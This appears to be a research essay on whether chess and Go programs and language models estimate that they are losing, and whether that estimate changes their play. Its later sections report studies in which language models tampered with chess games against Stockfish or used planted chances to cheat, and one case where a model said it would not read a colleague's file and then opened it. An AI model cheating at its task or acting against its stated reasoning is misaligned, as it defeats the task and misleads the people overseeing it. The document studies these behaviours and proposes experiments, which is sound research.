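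But they read the board only from the last layer. In Karvonen's networks, board probes were most accurate at layer 6 of 8 and around layer 12 of 16. A network could use the board in its middle layers to choose a move, and the last layer might hold only a leftover copy. Training a board probe together with the network didn't help much either, but that probe was also attached to the last layer. The two studies are therefore compatible, and repeating the attack with middle-layer probes would be a good way to test this. A search for "losing" has the same problem, because an edit that does nothing in one layer may still have an effect in an earlier one.

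### Why predicting moves could reward tracking who is ahead

A network learns what helps its training task, so it matters whether knowing who is ahead helps to predict moves. Knowing which moves are bad clearly helps. Balogh and Jelasity write that training on strong games is "highly biased by a strategic value function", because good players avoid bad moves almost as they avoid illegal ones. But comparing moves doesn't require a good estimate of the position as a whole. TD-Gammon chose moves at master level even though its estimates of how far ahead it was were inaccurate, because the errors were similar for all the available moves.

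The overall estimate becomes useful for predicting people's moves if they choose differently when they are behind. Chess players often learn to exchange pieces when ahead and avoid exchanges when behind. Suppose that players who are ahead take 60% of their opportunities to exchange queens, players who are behind take 20%, and both situations are equally common. A network that ignores who is ahead can do no better than predicting 40% every time. Its average error is 0.67, measured as −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to what the player did. A network that tracks who is ahead can predict 60% and 20%, which reduces the error to 0.59. Over millions of games, training could easily pick up such a difference. But a piece count would often give most of the benefit, so training need not produce anything more sophisticated.

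Resignations provide a more direct incentive to estimate who is losing. Balogh and Jelasity's networks also learn to predict a marker for the end of the game. People often resign when they are hopelessly behind, so recognising such positions helps a network predict the marker. The networks are never trained to predict the result, but part of their task is close to that.

Random games offer no such incentive. A player who picks legal moves at random plays the same way whether winning or losing, and the random games that Balogh and Jelasity used never end by resignation.

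### The missing probe

The chess work described so far concentrates on the board and on skill. A brief search found no published probe for who is winning in a move-only chess or Go model, though one may well exist. *ChessGPT* (2026), a personal project, describes probing a chess model for board position, tactics "and more", which could include who is winning.

Karvonen builds on Othello research in which Li and colleagues, and later Nanda and colleagues, decoded the board from networks trained on random games. Because the games were random, these networks are poor places to look for an estimate of who is losing, but they would make good controls. A probe could still read the number of discs on each side from them, because that number is a sum over the squares. Li and colleagues also trained a network on about 133,000 games between people, but attempts to read and edit its board went poorly,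 and Karvonen suspected that the small number of games was the cause. With enough human games, Othello would be a good test, because having more discs midway through a game is a poor guide to who will win.

The closest evidence comes from Go. In a comment on Du's article, the programmer whose early experiments led to KataGo describes a network he trained only to predict human players' next moves. When he displayed its internal numbers, he found a pattern that a Go player would recognise as predicted territory. The player with more territory wins, so adding up such a pattern over the board would give a rough estimate of who is ahead. He says that pure move prediction can produce the feature needed for basic value prediction.

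This observation is suggestive and fits the argument about incentives. But it rests on looking at pictures of the hidden state, without comparing them with those from an untrained network or editing that state to test whether the pattern matters. The network may also use territory only locally, to decide where a move is worth making, without adding it up.

The chess engine SOLIS shows what such an estimate might look like inside a network. In *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic*, Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues (2025) subtracted the engine's average hidden representation of positions won for Black from its average for positions won for White. This gave a single direction from losing to winning, which the engine follows to choose moves. But SOLIS was trained to arrange positions this way, using five million positions labelled with Stockfish's winning chances, so it is not evidence of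 whether a network trained only on moves would develop the same arrangement.

### An experiment that would settle it

Someone could train a network like Karvonen's on human games after removing everything from the records that reveals the result. A network that has to predict the characters "1-0" at the end of a game is being trained to predict who wins. The records should also omit end-of-game markers and the checkmate symbol, which Balogh and Jelasity's move notation already leaves out. As a control, a second network of the same design would learn from random legal games.

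The probe would then predict the results of new games between equally rated people, using one position with level material from each game. It would have to be more accurate than a linear probe trained directly on the board, and more accurate than the same probe on the random-game network. A stricter test would use pairs of positions that differ in one detail. For example, moving a single pawn may open an escape square that saves a king from checkmate. The probe's estimate should then change sharply, even though the material is the same.

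For the causal test, the researcher would average the hidden state over lost positions, subtract the average over won ones, and add the difference, the "losing" direction, to the hidden state in the layers where the probe works best. The researcher has to make a specific prediction in advance. For example, if people exchange queens 60% of the time when ahead and 20% when behind, adding the "losing" direction in a position that is going well should move the network's probability of exchanging queens from 60% towards 20%. The moves should stay legal; Karvonen required more than 98% legal moves in his skill edits. Adding a random direction of the same size, or the direction for weak players, shouldn't have the same effect.

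If the probe did no better than the one trained on the board, there would be no sign that the network estimates who is losing beyond what the placement of the pieces shows. If it did better but the edits had no effect in any layer, the network would contain the information, but there would be no evidence that it uses it. If both tests succeeded, they would show that a network can develop an estimate of who is losing, and use it, without being trained on the results of games. The estimate would describe the prospects of the people whose moves the network predicts.

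## Testing whether a falling estimate changes play

A program may behave differently when its estimate falls. Sometimes its programmers wrote a rule for this, such as resigning when the estimate drops below a certain number. The estimate then affects behaviour, but only because somebody connected the two. Other changes were unplanned. Go programs make pointless threats when they are far behind, and some language models have cheated at chess when losing. These changes are harder to interpret because a bad position and a low estimate usually occur together, and either could be the cause.

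### Resigning and taking extra time

A resignation rule compares the estimate with a fixed number. In the chess training run described earlier, AlphaZero resigned when its expected score fell to 5% or less. A threshold of 1% would have made it play on longer. The rule does not affect which moves the program chooses before it resigns.

Some programs take extra "panic time", as Deep Blue did, when a deeper search gives their best move a much lower score than the previous search did. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Time Management*, programs with a fixed time for the whole game typically assume that it will last another 25 to 40 moves and divide the remaining time by that number. With an hour left and 30 moves expected, each move gets two minutes. The program searches to increasing depths, getting a new score at each one. Suppose its best move scores +0.3 after 14 plies but −1.8 after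 15, because the deeper search has found a strong reply. If the two minutes are nearly up, the program needs extra time to look for a better move.

In Stockfish's source code, the part that manages the search stores the time manager alongside a previous best score and a series of scores from search iterations. A rule that reacts to a falling score would need numbers like these, but their presence doesn't show how much time a given drop adds.

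Panic time is a response to a falling score, whether or not the program is losing. A program that drops from +4 to +2 may get more than its usual two minutes, although it is still winning, while one that has stayed at −5 for twenty moves gets only the usual time. Subtracting two pawns from both the earlier and later scores would not change the drop, so it would not change the extra time either.

Other time rules respond to uncertainty. *Pachi* (Baudiš and Gailly, 2011) describes a Go program that takes longer when several moves look good or when a promising move has bad continuations. Baudiš and Gailly estimate that time management raised the program's Elo rating by 80 points, enough to score about 61% against an opponent of its earlier strength.

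The level of the score can also affect play without a special rule, because chess programs normally score a draw as 0. A program that can draw by repeating moves will do so if its best alternative scores −1, but will play on if that alternative scores +1. Subtracting two pawns from every evaluation except that of a draw would therefore make the program take the draw in the second case.

### Why Monte Carlo programs play worse when far behind

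In Go, the weaker player may start with up to nine extra stones on the board. *MCTS with Information Sharing* (Baudiš, 2011) compares how people and programs deal with this handicap. A strong human player who is far behind tends to play patiently and wait for mistakes. A program using Monte Carlo tree search looks for the move with the highest share of simulated wins. Ideally that would be a sophisticated trap, but in practice it is often the move that the simulations evaluate least accurately, and the opponent can easily refute it.

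The difficulty is that a program far behind loses almost all its simulated games whatever it plays, so its moves get nearly the same share of wins. Here is an invented example:

| Situation | Best move | Pointless threat | Pointless threat with false wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level game | 52% | 46% | 48% |
| Far behind | 3% | 2% | 4% |

The threat is worse than the best move in both situations. But some simulated opponents ignore it, and these false wins add two percentage points to its estimated win rate. The extra points don't change the program's choice in the level game, but they are enough to rank the threat first when the program is far behind.

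Chance also causes more mistakes when the program is far behind. With 1,000 simulations of each move and no false wins, the threat would come out ahead by luck about 8% of the time, compared with about 0.4% in the level game. This is because, as the shares approach zero, the difference between the moves shrinks faster than the random variation does.

The program still chooses moves by the same rule, but the estimates it compares are now closer together. Baudiš describes a similar problem in winning positions. Because almost every simulation is a win, a program makes moves that do little to protect its stones and carelessly enters dangerous sequences. Since the bad moves also appear when the program is far ahead, they aren't a response to losing as such.

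In the fourth game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo made the first of its two futile threats at move 87, when its estimate plunged. Kierulf points out that such threats lose points or at least reduce later opportunities. He thinks AlphaGo's value network would have rated the position lower after the exchange, but that nothing in the program allowed this rating to override the simulations. He jokingly calls the moves a "tantrum", although his explanation requires only that the simulations produced misleading averages. The timing is consistent with the low estimate affecting play, but the position was also bad by then, and a single game can't show which of the two led to the threats.

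### Dynamic komi

One remedy, called dynamic komi, is for the program to score its simulated games as if it were less far behind. Komi is the number of points White receives for moving second, usually 7.5 in an even game. The program changes this number only in its own calculations, so the real score stays the same.

In this invented example, a program that is about ten points behind simulates ten games for each of two moves:

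| Move | Program's final margins | Wins | Wins with 10 points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid move | −13.5, −12.5, −11.5, −10.5, −9.5, −8.5, −7.5, −5.5, −3.5, +0.5 | 1 | 6 |
| Pointless threat | −17.5, −16.5, −15.5, −14.5, −13.5, −12.5, −11.5, −10.5, +1.5, +4.5 | 2 | 2 |

With the real score, the program picks the threat because of two games in which the opponent ignored it. When ten points are added to its score, it picks the solid move because it now treats a loss by less than ten points as a win. The solid move keeps the game close enough for a later mistake by the opponent to change the result.

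Baudiš tested several ways of setting the komi in Pachi. The simplest is for handicap games and works against the side with the extra stones:

shift = 7 × (number of handicap stones) × (1 − move number / 200).

With six stones, the shift is 42 points at the start, 21 at move 100 and zero from move 200.

A second method is meant to keep the share of simulated wins between 45% and 50%. If the share falls below 45%, the program moves the komi one point in its own favour, and if the share rises above 50%, it moves the komi one point against itself. It repeats this several times while searching for a single move. If giving away points has already pushed the share below 45%, the program does not give them away again. Baudiš limited the bonus to 30 points, because with a limit of 100 the search would no longer reflect the real game. He also removed any bonus once the game was about 95% over, so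 that the program could resign if it could no longer catch up.

As long as the adjustment works, the winning percentage stays near 50% even in a lost game, so an observer has to use the size of the bonus to tell how far behind the program is.

Baudiš also tried a method that adjusts the komi according to the average score of the simulated games. The table shows results from games without a handicap:

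| Pachi's method | Opponent | Minutes per game | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | GNU Go | 3.6 | 27.3% ± 3.2% |
| win share | GNU Go | 3.6 | 29.0% ± 2.6% |
| average score | Pachi without dynamic komi | 3.6 | 46.0% ± 2.0% |
| win share | Pachi without dynamic komi | 3.6 | 54.2% ± 3.4% |
| win share | Pachi without dynamic komi | 10 | 55.6% ± 2.2% |
| win share | Pachi without dynamic komi | 20 | 59.4% ± 3.2% |
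| win share | Pachi without dynamic komi | 30 | 58.3% ± 3.4% |

The improvement against GNU Go, an independent program, is within the margin of error. The convincing gains come from games between two versions of Pachi, and Baudiš and Gailly later urged other researchers to avoid such experiments. The method based on the average score made Pachi weaker, so evening out the simulated games doesn't always help.

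Pachi started far behind in the handicap games where its opponent had the extra stones, so those games are more relevant to play in losing positions. In them, the win-share method helped but the simple formula didn't. The formula brought a major improvement only when Pachi had the extra stones.

By November 2011, Baudiš and Gailly had reported "scaling problems" with the win-share method and switched to a variant that aims for a share of 80% to 85%. They considered this variant great in handicap games but too greedy for points in the endgame.

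Kierulf's program SmartGo also uses dynamic komi. He doubts that it would have helped AlphaGo, because AlphaGo's value network learned to predict who wins but not by how many points.

### Allie's resignations and thinking time

A chess model called Allie learned from people when to resign and how long to think. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained it on 91 million fast games from Lichess. Allie receives the moves so far and the ratings of both players, and it has three outputs: a probability for each next move, the number of seconds a person would think, and the expected result. Resigning counts as one of the moves. For each position, the training loss is

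−log *p*(next move) + (predicted time − actual time)<sup>2</sup> + (predicted result − actual result)<sup>2</sup>.

The result is 1 if White wins, 0 for a draw and −1 if Black wins. Unlike Karvonen's move-only models, Allie was trained to predict this result.

In the resignation test, Zhang and colleagues counted Allie as resigning if it gave resignation a higher probability than every legal move and predicted a result below −0.9 for its own side. A predicted result of −0.9 is equivalent to an expected score of 5%, AlphaZero's threshold. By this standard, Allie resigned in 86.4% of the positions in which the human player resigned, and in 0.1% of those in which the human played on.

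The 0.1% matters more than it seems to, because a game has at most one resignation but many positions where the human plays on. Suppose there are 1,000 games of 70 positions each, and 500 of the games end by resignation. Allie would resign when the human did 432 times. It would also resign in about 70 of the other 69,500 positions, so about one in seven of its resignations would come where the human played on. Some of these positions may be just as hopeless, since people don't always resign as soon as they could.

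Allie's resignations track its position, but partly because the −0.9 condition guarantees it. The predicted result is a sensible basis for this condition. It correlated with game results about as well as Stockfish's evaluation after searching a million positions, and sometimes better, perhaps because Allie also had the players' ratings. The figures don't show how well the learned part works on its own. Dropping the −0.9 condition and counting the resignations again would test this.

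In Allie, the predicted result also has no direct influence on the probability of resigning, because the network computes each of its three outputs using a separate weighted sum of the last layer's values. Both could depend on a shared estimate in an earlier layer. But the network might also have learned that people resign after, say, losing a queen, without using any estimate of the result.

The predicted thinking times correlated with the actual ones at 0.697, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Zhang and colleagues don't report whether the predictions rise after a setback. If they do, one version of Allie would search more after a setback, because it sets its number of simulations in proportion to the predicted time. It would then behave somewhat like a program with panic time, although it has no explicit rule about falling scores.

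People who played Allie gave conflicting accounts of how it behaved when losing. One player wrote that it resigned when a human would and became "demotivated" as it was losing. Another had never got it to resign. A third said the least human thing about it was its willingness to exchange pieces when a piece down. Chess players often learn to avoid exchanges when behind, so this comment is evidence that Allie does not respond to being behind in that way. These are impressions from a few games, and the players knew they were facing a program.

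### Changing only the estimate

To isolate the effect of the estimate, a tester would keep the position fixed, change the estimate inside the program, and record any change in moves, thinking time or resignations. The most informative tests would lower the estimate in a good position or raise it in a lost one. The second case occurred by accident when KataGo kept a high estimate after its ring of stones was lost and didn't react to the danger. But the high estimate may not have caused the bad moves, because the same flaw in the network could have produced both.

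AlphaZero resigns according to a hand-written rule, so the effect of changing the rule's input is predictable. If the tester lowers the number the rule receives but leaves the values used in search unchanged, the program will resign earlier and otherwise play the same moves.

For Allie, the tester would have to edit the hidden state before the network computes the predicted result, so that this prediction falls from 0.5 to −0.5, for example, while a probe still finds the same pieces on the same squares. Changing the predicted result after the network has computed it could affect the −0.9 condition, and search in the versions that use search, but not the learned probability of resigning or the predicted thinking time. If editing the hidden state raised the probability of resigning much more than random edits of the same size did, this would be evidence that resignation depends on an internal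 estimate of the result.

Dynamic komi comes close to this test because it changes the program's internal scoring while the board stays the same. But it also changes which final scores count as wins, so a better move might be due to the new goal rather than the higher estimate. One could separate these explanations by keeping the real komi and adding 40 percentage points to every move's share of wins. This would leave the choice of move unchanged, just as subtracting two pawns from every chess evaluation would, so a higher estimate alone can't explain a better move.

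Neither Baudiš nor Zhang and colleagues changed the estimate alone. Karvonen edited a network's representation of player skill, which shows that the method can work on a related quantity. It is unclear whether anyone has similarly edited a network's estimate of the result and published the effect on resignations or thinking time.

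## Judging language models that say they are losing

A language model can write "I am losing" in the middle of a chess game, so researchers can get a stated assessment without probing its hidden state. But that statement is harder to interpret than the output of a value head, which is trained to predict the results of games. A language model learns mainly by predicting text, and its training may never have checked its statements about chess against the result of a game.

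### Three routes to the same sentence

A language model that says it is losing could have worked this out from the board, or it could be repeating chess commentary. Language models have usually read a lot of commentary, unlike chess models trained only on moves. Commentators tend to write that a player is lost after losing their queen. A model that has picked up this habit will write the same even when the player sacrificed the queen to force checkmate.

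A model may also say that it is losing because it knows its opponent is strong. If the prompt names Stockfish as the opponent, the model can write "I am going to lose" before the first move. This is a good forecast of the result, but it isn't based on the position. If a model loses 98 of 100 games against Stockfish and writes "I am losing" on move 20 of every game, a tester who checks only the results will find it 98% accurate.

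Switching sides can show whether a model judges the board or relies on the opponent's name. The tester gives the model Stockfish's side of the same 100 positions, still with Stockfish as the opponent, and asks which side is better. A model that judges the board should now usually prefer its own side, while one that relies on the opponent's name will still prefer the opponent's. Positions with a sound queen sacrifice would reveal a model that relies on commentators' habits.

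### ChessQA's five options

In *ChessQA*, Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025) tested such judgements without an opponent. They gave language models a position in standard text notation and asked for Stockfish's evaluation in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) from White's point of view. The models had to choose −400, −200, 0, +200 or +400. The test has 500 positions, 100 for each option, and each position's Stockfish score is within 50 centipawns of the right answer. They left out positions with a forced mate and prompted the models to think several moves ahead.

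Guessing would get 20% of the answers right. The best of the 15 models, GPT-5 with extended reasoning, got 40% right, although it wrote almost 15,000 tokens (word fragments) per position on average. It got 97% right on questions about the rules and where the pieces are.

Chance can't explain the 40%. Guessing would produce about 100 correct answers with a standard deviation of 9, and GPT-5 gave about 200. It is less clear how often GPT-5 mistook the losing side for the winning one, because the scoring treats every wrong option alike. Two invented models illustrate the problem:

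| Stockfish's evaluation | Model that knows the side but guesses the size | Model that is one step too cautious |
|---|---|---|
| −400 | −400 or −200 | −200 |
| −200 | −400 or −200 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +200 | +200 or +400 | 0 |
| +400 | +200 or +400 | +200 |
| Correct answers | 60% | 20% |

Neither model ever rates the wrong side as better, yet the second scores no better than guessing. Counting GPT-5's answers in each of the five groups would show how many lost positions it mistook for won ones.

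The difference between −200 and −400 also says little about whether a side is losing. On Stockfish's current scale, with 58 points of material on the board, a side at −200 already has a 99% chance of losing to another copy of Stockfish. The exact percentage may differ for ChessQA, whose labels come from older analyses on the chess server Lichess, but part of the test measures how precisely a model scores positions that are lost either way.

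Some wrong verdicts probably come from misreading the board. GPT-5 sometimes put a knight on the wrong square or invented a piece. When Wen and colleagues added a list of the pieces to the prompts, accuracy over the whole benchmark rose from 14.5% to 23.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and from 24.1% to 31.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A model that overlooks White's rook may therefore write that White is losing, a verdict that might be correct if the rook were not there.

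A piece count like Shannon's would be a harder baseline to beat than guessing, because counting material alone probably puts many of the 500 positions in roughly the right group.

### Stronger play by newer models

Language models have become much better at chess since GPT-5. In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) had several models play 32 games each against eight chess engines and estimated the models' ratings on Lichess's scale. They also checked the models' preferred moves in 1,000 positions from human games, counting a move as a mistake if it lowered the expected win rate by at least 10 percentage points.

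| Model | Estimated rating | Moves that were not mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 2697 | 97.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 | 73.6% |

QUEEN is the paper's own model, and the other three are general-purpose models from Google and OpenAI. The median grandmaster has a Lichess rating of 2730. The models' ratings are rough because each is based on only 32 games, but ChessQA's 40% figure is clearly no longer a reliable guide to what the best models can do.

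The prompt also asked the general-purpose models for a numerical evaluation of each position. Bhaskar and colleagues don't report how accurate these evaluations were, and the ratings don't show it, because a program can choose good moves even when its estimates are poor, as TD-Gammon did.

### How QUEEN puts a hidden state into words

QUEEN connects a Leela Chess Zero network to SmolLM3, a small general-purpose language model with almost no chess training. Leela receives the position, and SmolLM3 writes the analysis.

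The connection consists of 16 added layers, placed before every second layer of the language model up to its 31st. Each one takes the language model's current hidden state *h* and computes a query *q* from it. From Leela's hidden state for each square *s*, it computes a key *k*<sub>*s*</sub>, which determines how relevant the square is, and a content vector *u*<sub>*s*</sub>, which carries the information to pass on. In simplified form, the added layer does this:

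weight of square *s* = e<sup>*q*·*k*<sub>*s*</sub></sup> / (sum of e<sup>*q*·*k*<sub>*r*</sub></sup> over all 64 squares *r*),

new *h* = *h* + tanh(α) × (sum of weight × *u*<sub>*s*</sub> over all squares).

If the query matches the keys of only two squares, and matches them equally well, the language model receives the average of those two squares' content. The number α starts at 0, so the language model first works as if Leela weren't there, and training gradually connects the two.

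Bhaskar and colleagues first trained only the connection and some new word tokens, leaving both networks unchanged. The training questions were about which piece stands on a square, which moves are legal, how much material each side has, and what the board looks like after up to eight more moves. Next, the model learned the format of an analysis from about 8,400 examples written by GPT-5.6 Sol. Each example ends with a recommended move, a line of play and an evaluation.

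Bhaskar and colleagues then trained QUEEN further in seven rounds. In each round, QUEEN analysed the positions after three promising moves, and another language model combined the three analyses into one. That model had to recommend the move with the lowest evaluation for the opponent, which is one step of minimax applied to written analyses. The researchers then replaced the number in the combined evaluation with Stockfish's and trained QUEEN on the result.

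When QUEEN writes that Black is winning by 5.22 pawns, it has therefore learned to produce that number much as a value head does, but with Stockfish's score as the target instead of a game result. Nothing similar corrects the words around the number. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, gave QUEEN 2.76 out of 5 for the accuracy of its chess concepts and gave its own analyses 3.61. GPT-5.6 Sol is hardly a neutral judge of its own work, but QUEEN does sometimes describe tactics that aren't on the board.

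QUEEN can't base its verdict on the opponent's reputation, because SmolLM3 gets the same short instruction for every position, and that instruction doesn't identify the opponent, list earlier moves or describe the board. Its only information about the position comes through Leela's hidden states. Removing Leela from an early version and supplying the board as text cut that version's rate of mistake-free first moves in tactical puzzles from 73.9% to 9.7%.

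QUEEN writes its numerical evaluation after the analysis, so the number could still come directly from Leela's hidden states or from the text of the analysis. One test would be to keep a written analysis of a won position and swap in the hidden states of a lost one just before QUEEN writes the number. If the number changed sign, it would depend on the hidden states at that point.

### Palisade's games against Stockfish

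Prompts for general-purpose models often describe the opponent and the goal as well as the position, and this matters for the best-known claim about language models that are losing. In February 2025, Palisade Research, an organization that assesses risks from AI, published a study in which language models played Stockfish and sometimes tampered with the game. TIME (2025) reported that models did this "when sensing defeat". Popular Science ran the headline *AI tries to cheat at chess when it's losing*, and Morris (2025), in *Sore loser*, treated the behaviour as a dislike of losing.

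Palisade tested seven models, which always played Black and had the task of winning against "a powerful chess engine". They could write down their reasoning before each move. Each model played hundreds of games between 10 January and 13 February 2025, according to Schneier on Security's *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules* (2025). The table combines its figures with those in Klein's *Sign Of Real Intelligence?* for a second prompt, which described Stockfish as "exceptionally strong" and "immune to confusion".

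| Model | Attempts with the ordinary prompt | Attempts with the second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 37% of games | not given |
| R1 (DeepSeek) | 11% of games | not given |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | almost none | over two-thirds |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | almost none | over two-thirds |

The final version of o1, which OpenAI released after the preview, didn't tamper. All these models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

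### Whether a losing position caused the tampering

None of these accounts describes games that the model began in a winning position, so they can't show whether models tamper more when they are losing. They also don't describe the model rating its position before tampering, which would be needed to tell whether an estimate played any part in the tampering.

A model playing Black against Stockfish is soon losing and stays that way, so almost any behaviour will coincide with a losing position. Suppose that Black is losing on 95% of its turns and that a model tampers once in each of 37 games, on a randomly chosen turn. About 35 of the 37 tampering attempts would come from losing positions, even though the position did not influence them.

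The written reasoning offers some support for the headline. Schneier on Security describes a game in which o1-preview was losing and wrote that it needed "to completely pivot" its approach. But the model then discussed the wording of the task, which it read as an instruction to win but "not necessarily to win fairly". In another game, Popular Science reports, the model turned to tampering after concluding that it couldn't beat Stockfish, which it could have concluded before the first move.

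Written reasoning can also be a poor guide to what a model does next. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for cheating by language models, describes a protein-design task in which Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's work and would do its own, then opened the colleague's file in its next action. A model's statement that it is losing may similarly have little to do with what it does next.

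The second prompt is the stronger evidence, because it changed only the description of the opponent. The engine, colour and starting position were the same in both groups of games, yet the cheating rate for two models rose from almost zero to over two-thirds. TIME's headline, "When AI Thinks It Will Lose, It Sometimes Cheats", fits this result better than "when it's losing" does, since a description of the opponent can lower a model's forecast of its chances without changing the board. But the study didn't measure the models' forecasts. They may have taken the added words as a hint that ordinary chess was pointless and that the researchers expected something else.

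### Separating the position from the opponent

A better experiment would vary the position and the opponent's description independently. It would start each game from a randomly chosen position that Stockfish rates as clearly winning or clearly losing for the model. Half the prompts would call the opponent a powerful engine, and the other half would say nothing about it. The opportunity to tamper would be the same throughout. The three explanations then predict different results, shown here with invented rates of tampering:

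| What drives tampering | Winning, opponent not described | Losing, opponent not described | Winning, "powerful engine" | Losing, "powerful engine" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the position | 5% | 35% | 5% | 35% |
| the opponent's description | 5% | 5% | 35% | 35% |
| a forecast based on both | 5% | 20% | 20% | 50% |

With 100 games in each group, the difference between 5% and 35% would have a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, so it would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Bhaskar and colleagues often paid more than $15 per game for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that price, the 400 games would cost at least $6,000, which is affordable.

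The actual opponent shouldn't be Stockfish at full strength. A model four pawns ahead may still expect to lose to Stockfish, so tampering from that position wouldn't be evidence against the claim that a low estimate leads to tampering. Against an opponent weaker than the model, a won position would also have a high expected result. The model might also infer the opponent's strength from the opponent's moves, so the comparison is cleanest in the first few turns.

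A further step would separate the effect of the position from the effect of the model's estimate of it. Before each move, the tester copies the conversation and asks in the copy who is winning, so that the question doesn't influence the game. The informative positions are those that the model misjudges. If it tampers in won positions that it rates as lost, but not in lost positions that it rates as won, its behaviour follows its estimate rather than the actual position. ChessQA's results suggest that misjudged positions would be easy to find, at least for the models tested there.

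Other work has used parts of this design. In *Game Arena* (2026), language models play chess from 20 popular opening positions, and Stockfish records how the advantage develops. Those openings are nearly level, so this design would need openings that favor one side more strongly. *GENSTRAT* (2026) compares how language models play when they know their programmed opponent's strategy and when they don't, with the same cards dealt in both cases. However, it measures how well the models play, not whether they cheat.

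### Cheating from a favourable position

CheatBench comes closest to the missing comparison. In its board games, a model plays chess or Go from a favourable position against an opponent that the prompt describes as another model. Phan and colleagues count any attempt to use a planted opportunity to cheat, even if it fails. Claude Opus 5.5 made no such attempts. Claude Fable 5.1 made them in 2% of games, GPT-6 Astra in 25%, GPT-6 Sol in 82%, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 93% and Grok 4.7 in 100%.

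A bad starting position is therefore not necessary for cheating. Some models may have lost their advantage before they cheated, and the published rates don't separate those games from games in which the model was still ahead. There are also no matching games that started from unfavourable positions. Even in such games, losing couldn't raise Grok 4.7's cheating rate, which is already at the maximum. GPT-6 Astra, whose rate is 25%, would be a more useful subject.

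Phan and colleagues also tested how the prompt's wording affected cheating, using an earlier chess environment by Valentine (2026). The original instruction was to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms". When Phan and colleagues instead asked models to demonstrate their chess ability "with other players", cheating fell sharply.

This agrees with Palisade's second prompt, but it has the same ambiguity. The new sentence makes the opponent sound weaker, which could raise a model's forecast. It also makes clear that the model should play the chess itself. Phan and colleagues point out that the original prompt left it uncertain whether help from an engine was allowed. A prompt that said "demonstrate your chess ability against the best engine in the world" would keep the task clear without making the opponent sound weaker. It is unclear whether anyone has tried this, or has compared winning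 and losing positions while recording the model's verdict on its position before it cheats.

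## Testing whether the estimate is about the program itself

When AlphaZero plays against itself, one network rates the position for both players. Suppose it is White's turn and the network's value head puts White's expected result at −0.6. White makes a sensible move, the program switches the board to Black's perspective, and the same network gives Black about +0.6. Because the program is playing both sides, neither estimate means that the program itself is winning or losing.

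In a match against someone else, the program around the network keeps track of which colour it is playing. If it is playing White, it can use a low estimate for White to decide whether to resign, with no further information. But the network's estimate of −0.6 is the same whoever is playing White, because its input describes the position and not the players. The estimate would be about the program in a stronger sense only if it depended on how well this particular program plays.

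### How ability could enter the estimate

A program's playing ability can affect its estimate through training. If it draws many favourable rook endings in self-play because it often fails to win them, its value head will learn to give the stronger side a lower estimate.

KataGo's predicted final score similarly depended on the version's style of play as well as on the position. In the forum discussion *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, KataGo's developer explains that different training runs produce slightly more aggressive or more cautious versions of the program, and that these differences add up over a game. He planned to replace the predicted score with a "lead", the number of points by which a player is better off than in a fair game. The programming library *katago-analysis* lists both a lead and a self-play score among the network's outputs.

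The player in the training games may be much weaker than the program in use. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), KataGo saved computation by doing a full search on only a quarter of the turns in its training games. A full search used 600 playouts (simulated lines of play), later raised to 1,000, and the other turns used 100, later raised to 200. The network's value head learned its estimates from the results of these games. Running the same network with a million playouts per move produces a much stronger player but doesn't change the network's own estimate for a position.

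An estimate can also depend on ability because the program is given information about the players, as Allie is given their ratings, or because the program calculates the estimate from its own move probabilities.

### The Bellman relation

The Bellman relation is the rule by which Sandmann and colleagues explained Leela's low estimate as an average. Under this rule, the value of a position is the average of the values after each possible move, weighted by how often the player chooses that move:

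*V*<sup>π</sup>(*s*) = Σ<sub>*m*</sub> π(*m* | *s*) *V*<sup>π</sup>(*s* → *m*).

Here π(*m* | *s*) is the probability that policy π plays move *m* in position *s*, and *s* → *m* is the position after that move. All values are from the viewpoint of the player choosing the move, so a program whose network rates positions for the side to move must swap wins and losses after each move.

In an invented example, a player has three moves:

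| Move | Chance of winning after it | How often a weak player chooses it | How often a strong player chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| quiet move | 10% | 70% | 15% |
| sacrifice | 90% | 20% | 80% |
| exchange | 40% | 10% | 5% |

The weak player's chance of winning is 0.7 × 10% + 0.2 × 90% + 0.1 × 40% = 29%. The strong player's chance is 75.5%, even if both play equally well after this move. An estimate of 29% for this position would fit the weak player but not the strong one.

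One test requires no games. It compares the value head's estimate for a position with the average of its estimates after each move, weighted by the network's own move probabilities. The training loss doesn't directly require the two to agree.

### Leela's estimates for the puzzles it misses

Sandmann and colleagues made this comparison on the 8,648 winning puzzles that Leela's network misses without search, and on 23,601 puzzles that it solves:

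| Puzzles | Estimate | Win | Draw | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| missed | value head | 21.6% | 42.1% | 36.3% |
| missed | average over the network's own moves | 23.0% | 36.0% | 41.1% |
| solved | value head | 63.0% | 21.6% | 15.4% |
| solved | average over the network's own moves | 70.4% | 13.6% | 16.0% |

For the missed puzzles, the two estimates of the chance of winning differ by only 1.4 percentage points. The winning move contributes 12.8 points of the 23.0% (its 16.9% probability times the roughly 76% chance of winning after it). Most of the rest comes from moves that lead to a draw or a slight advantage, after which the value head still gives some chance of winning.

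In every solved puzzle, the network's most probable move is the right one, so a program that always plays that move would never start with a losing move. The average still includes a 16.0% chance of losing, partly because the network gives losing moves some probability. The value head's estimate of 15.4% is close to this, so it fits a player who picks moves at random according to the network's probabilities better than one who always plays the most probable move.

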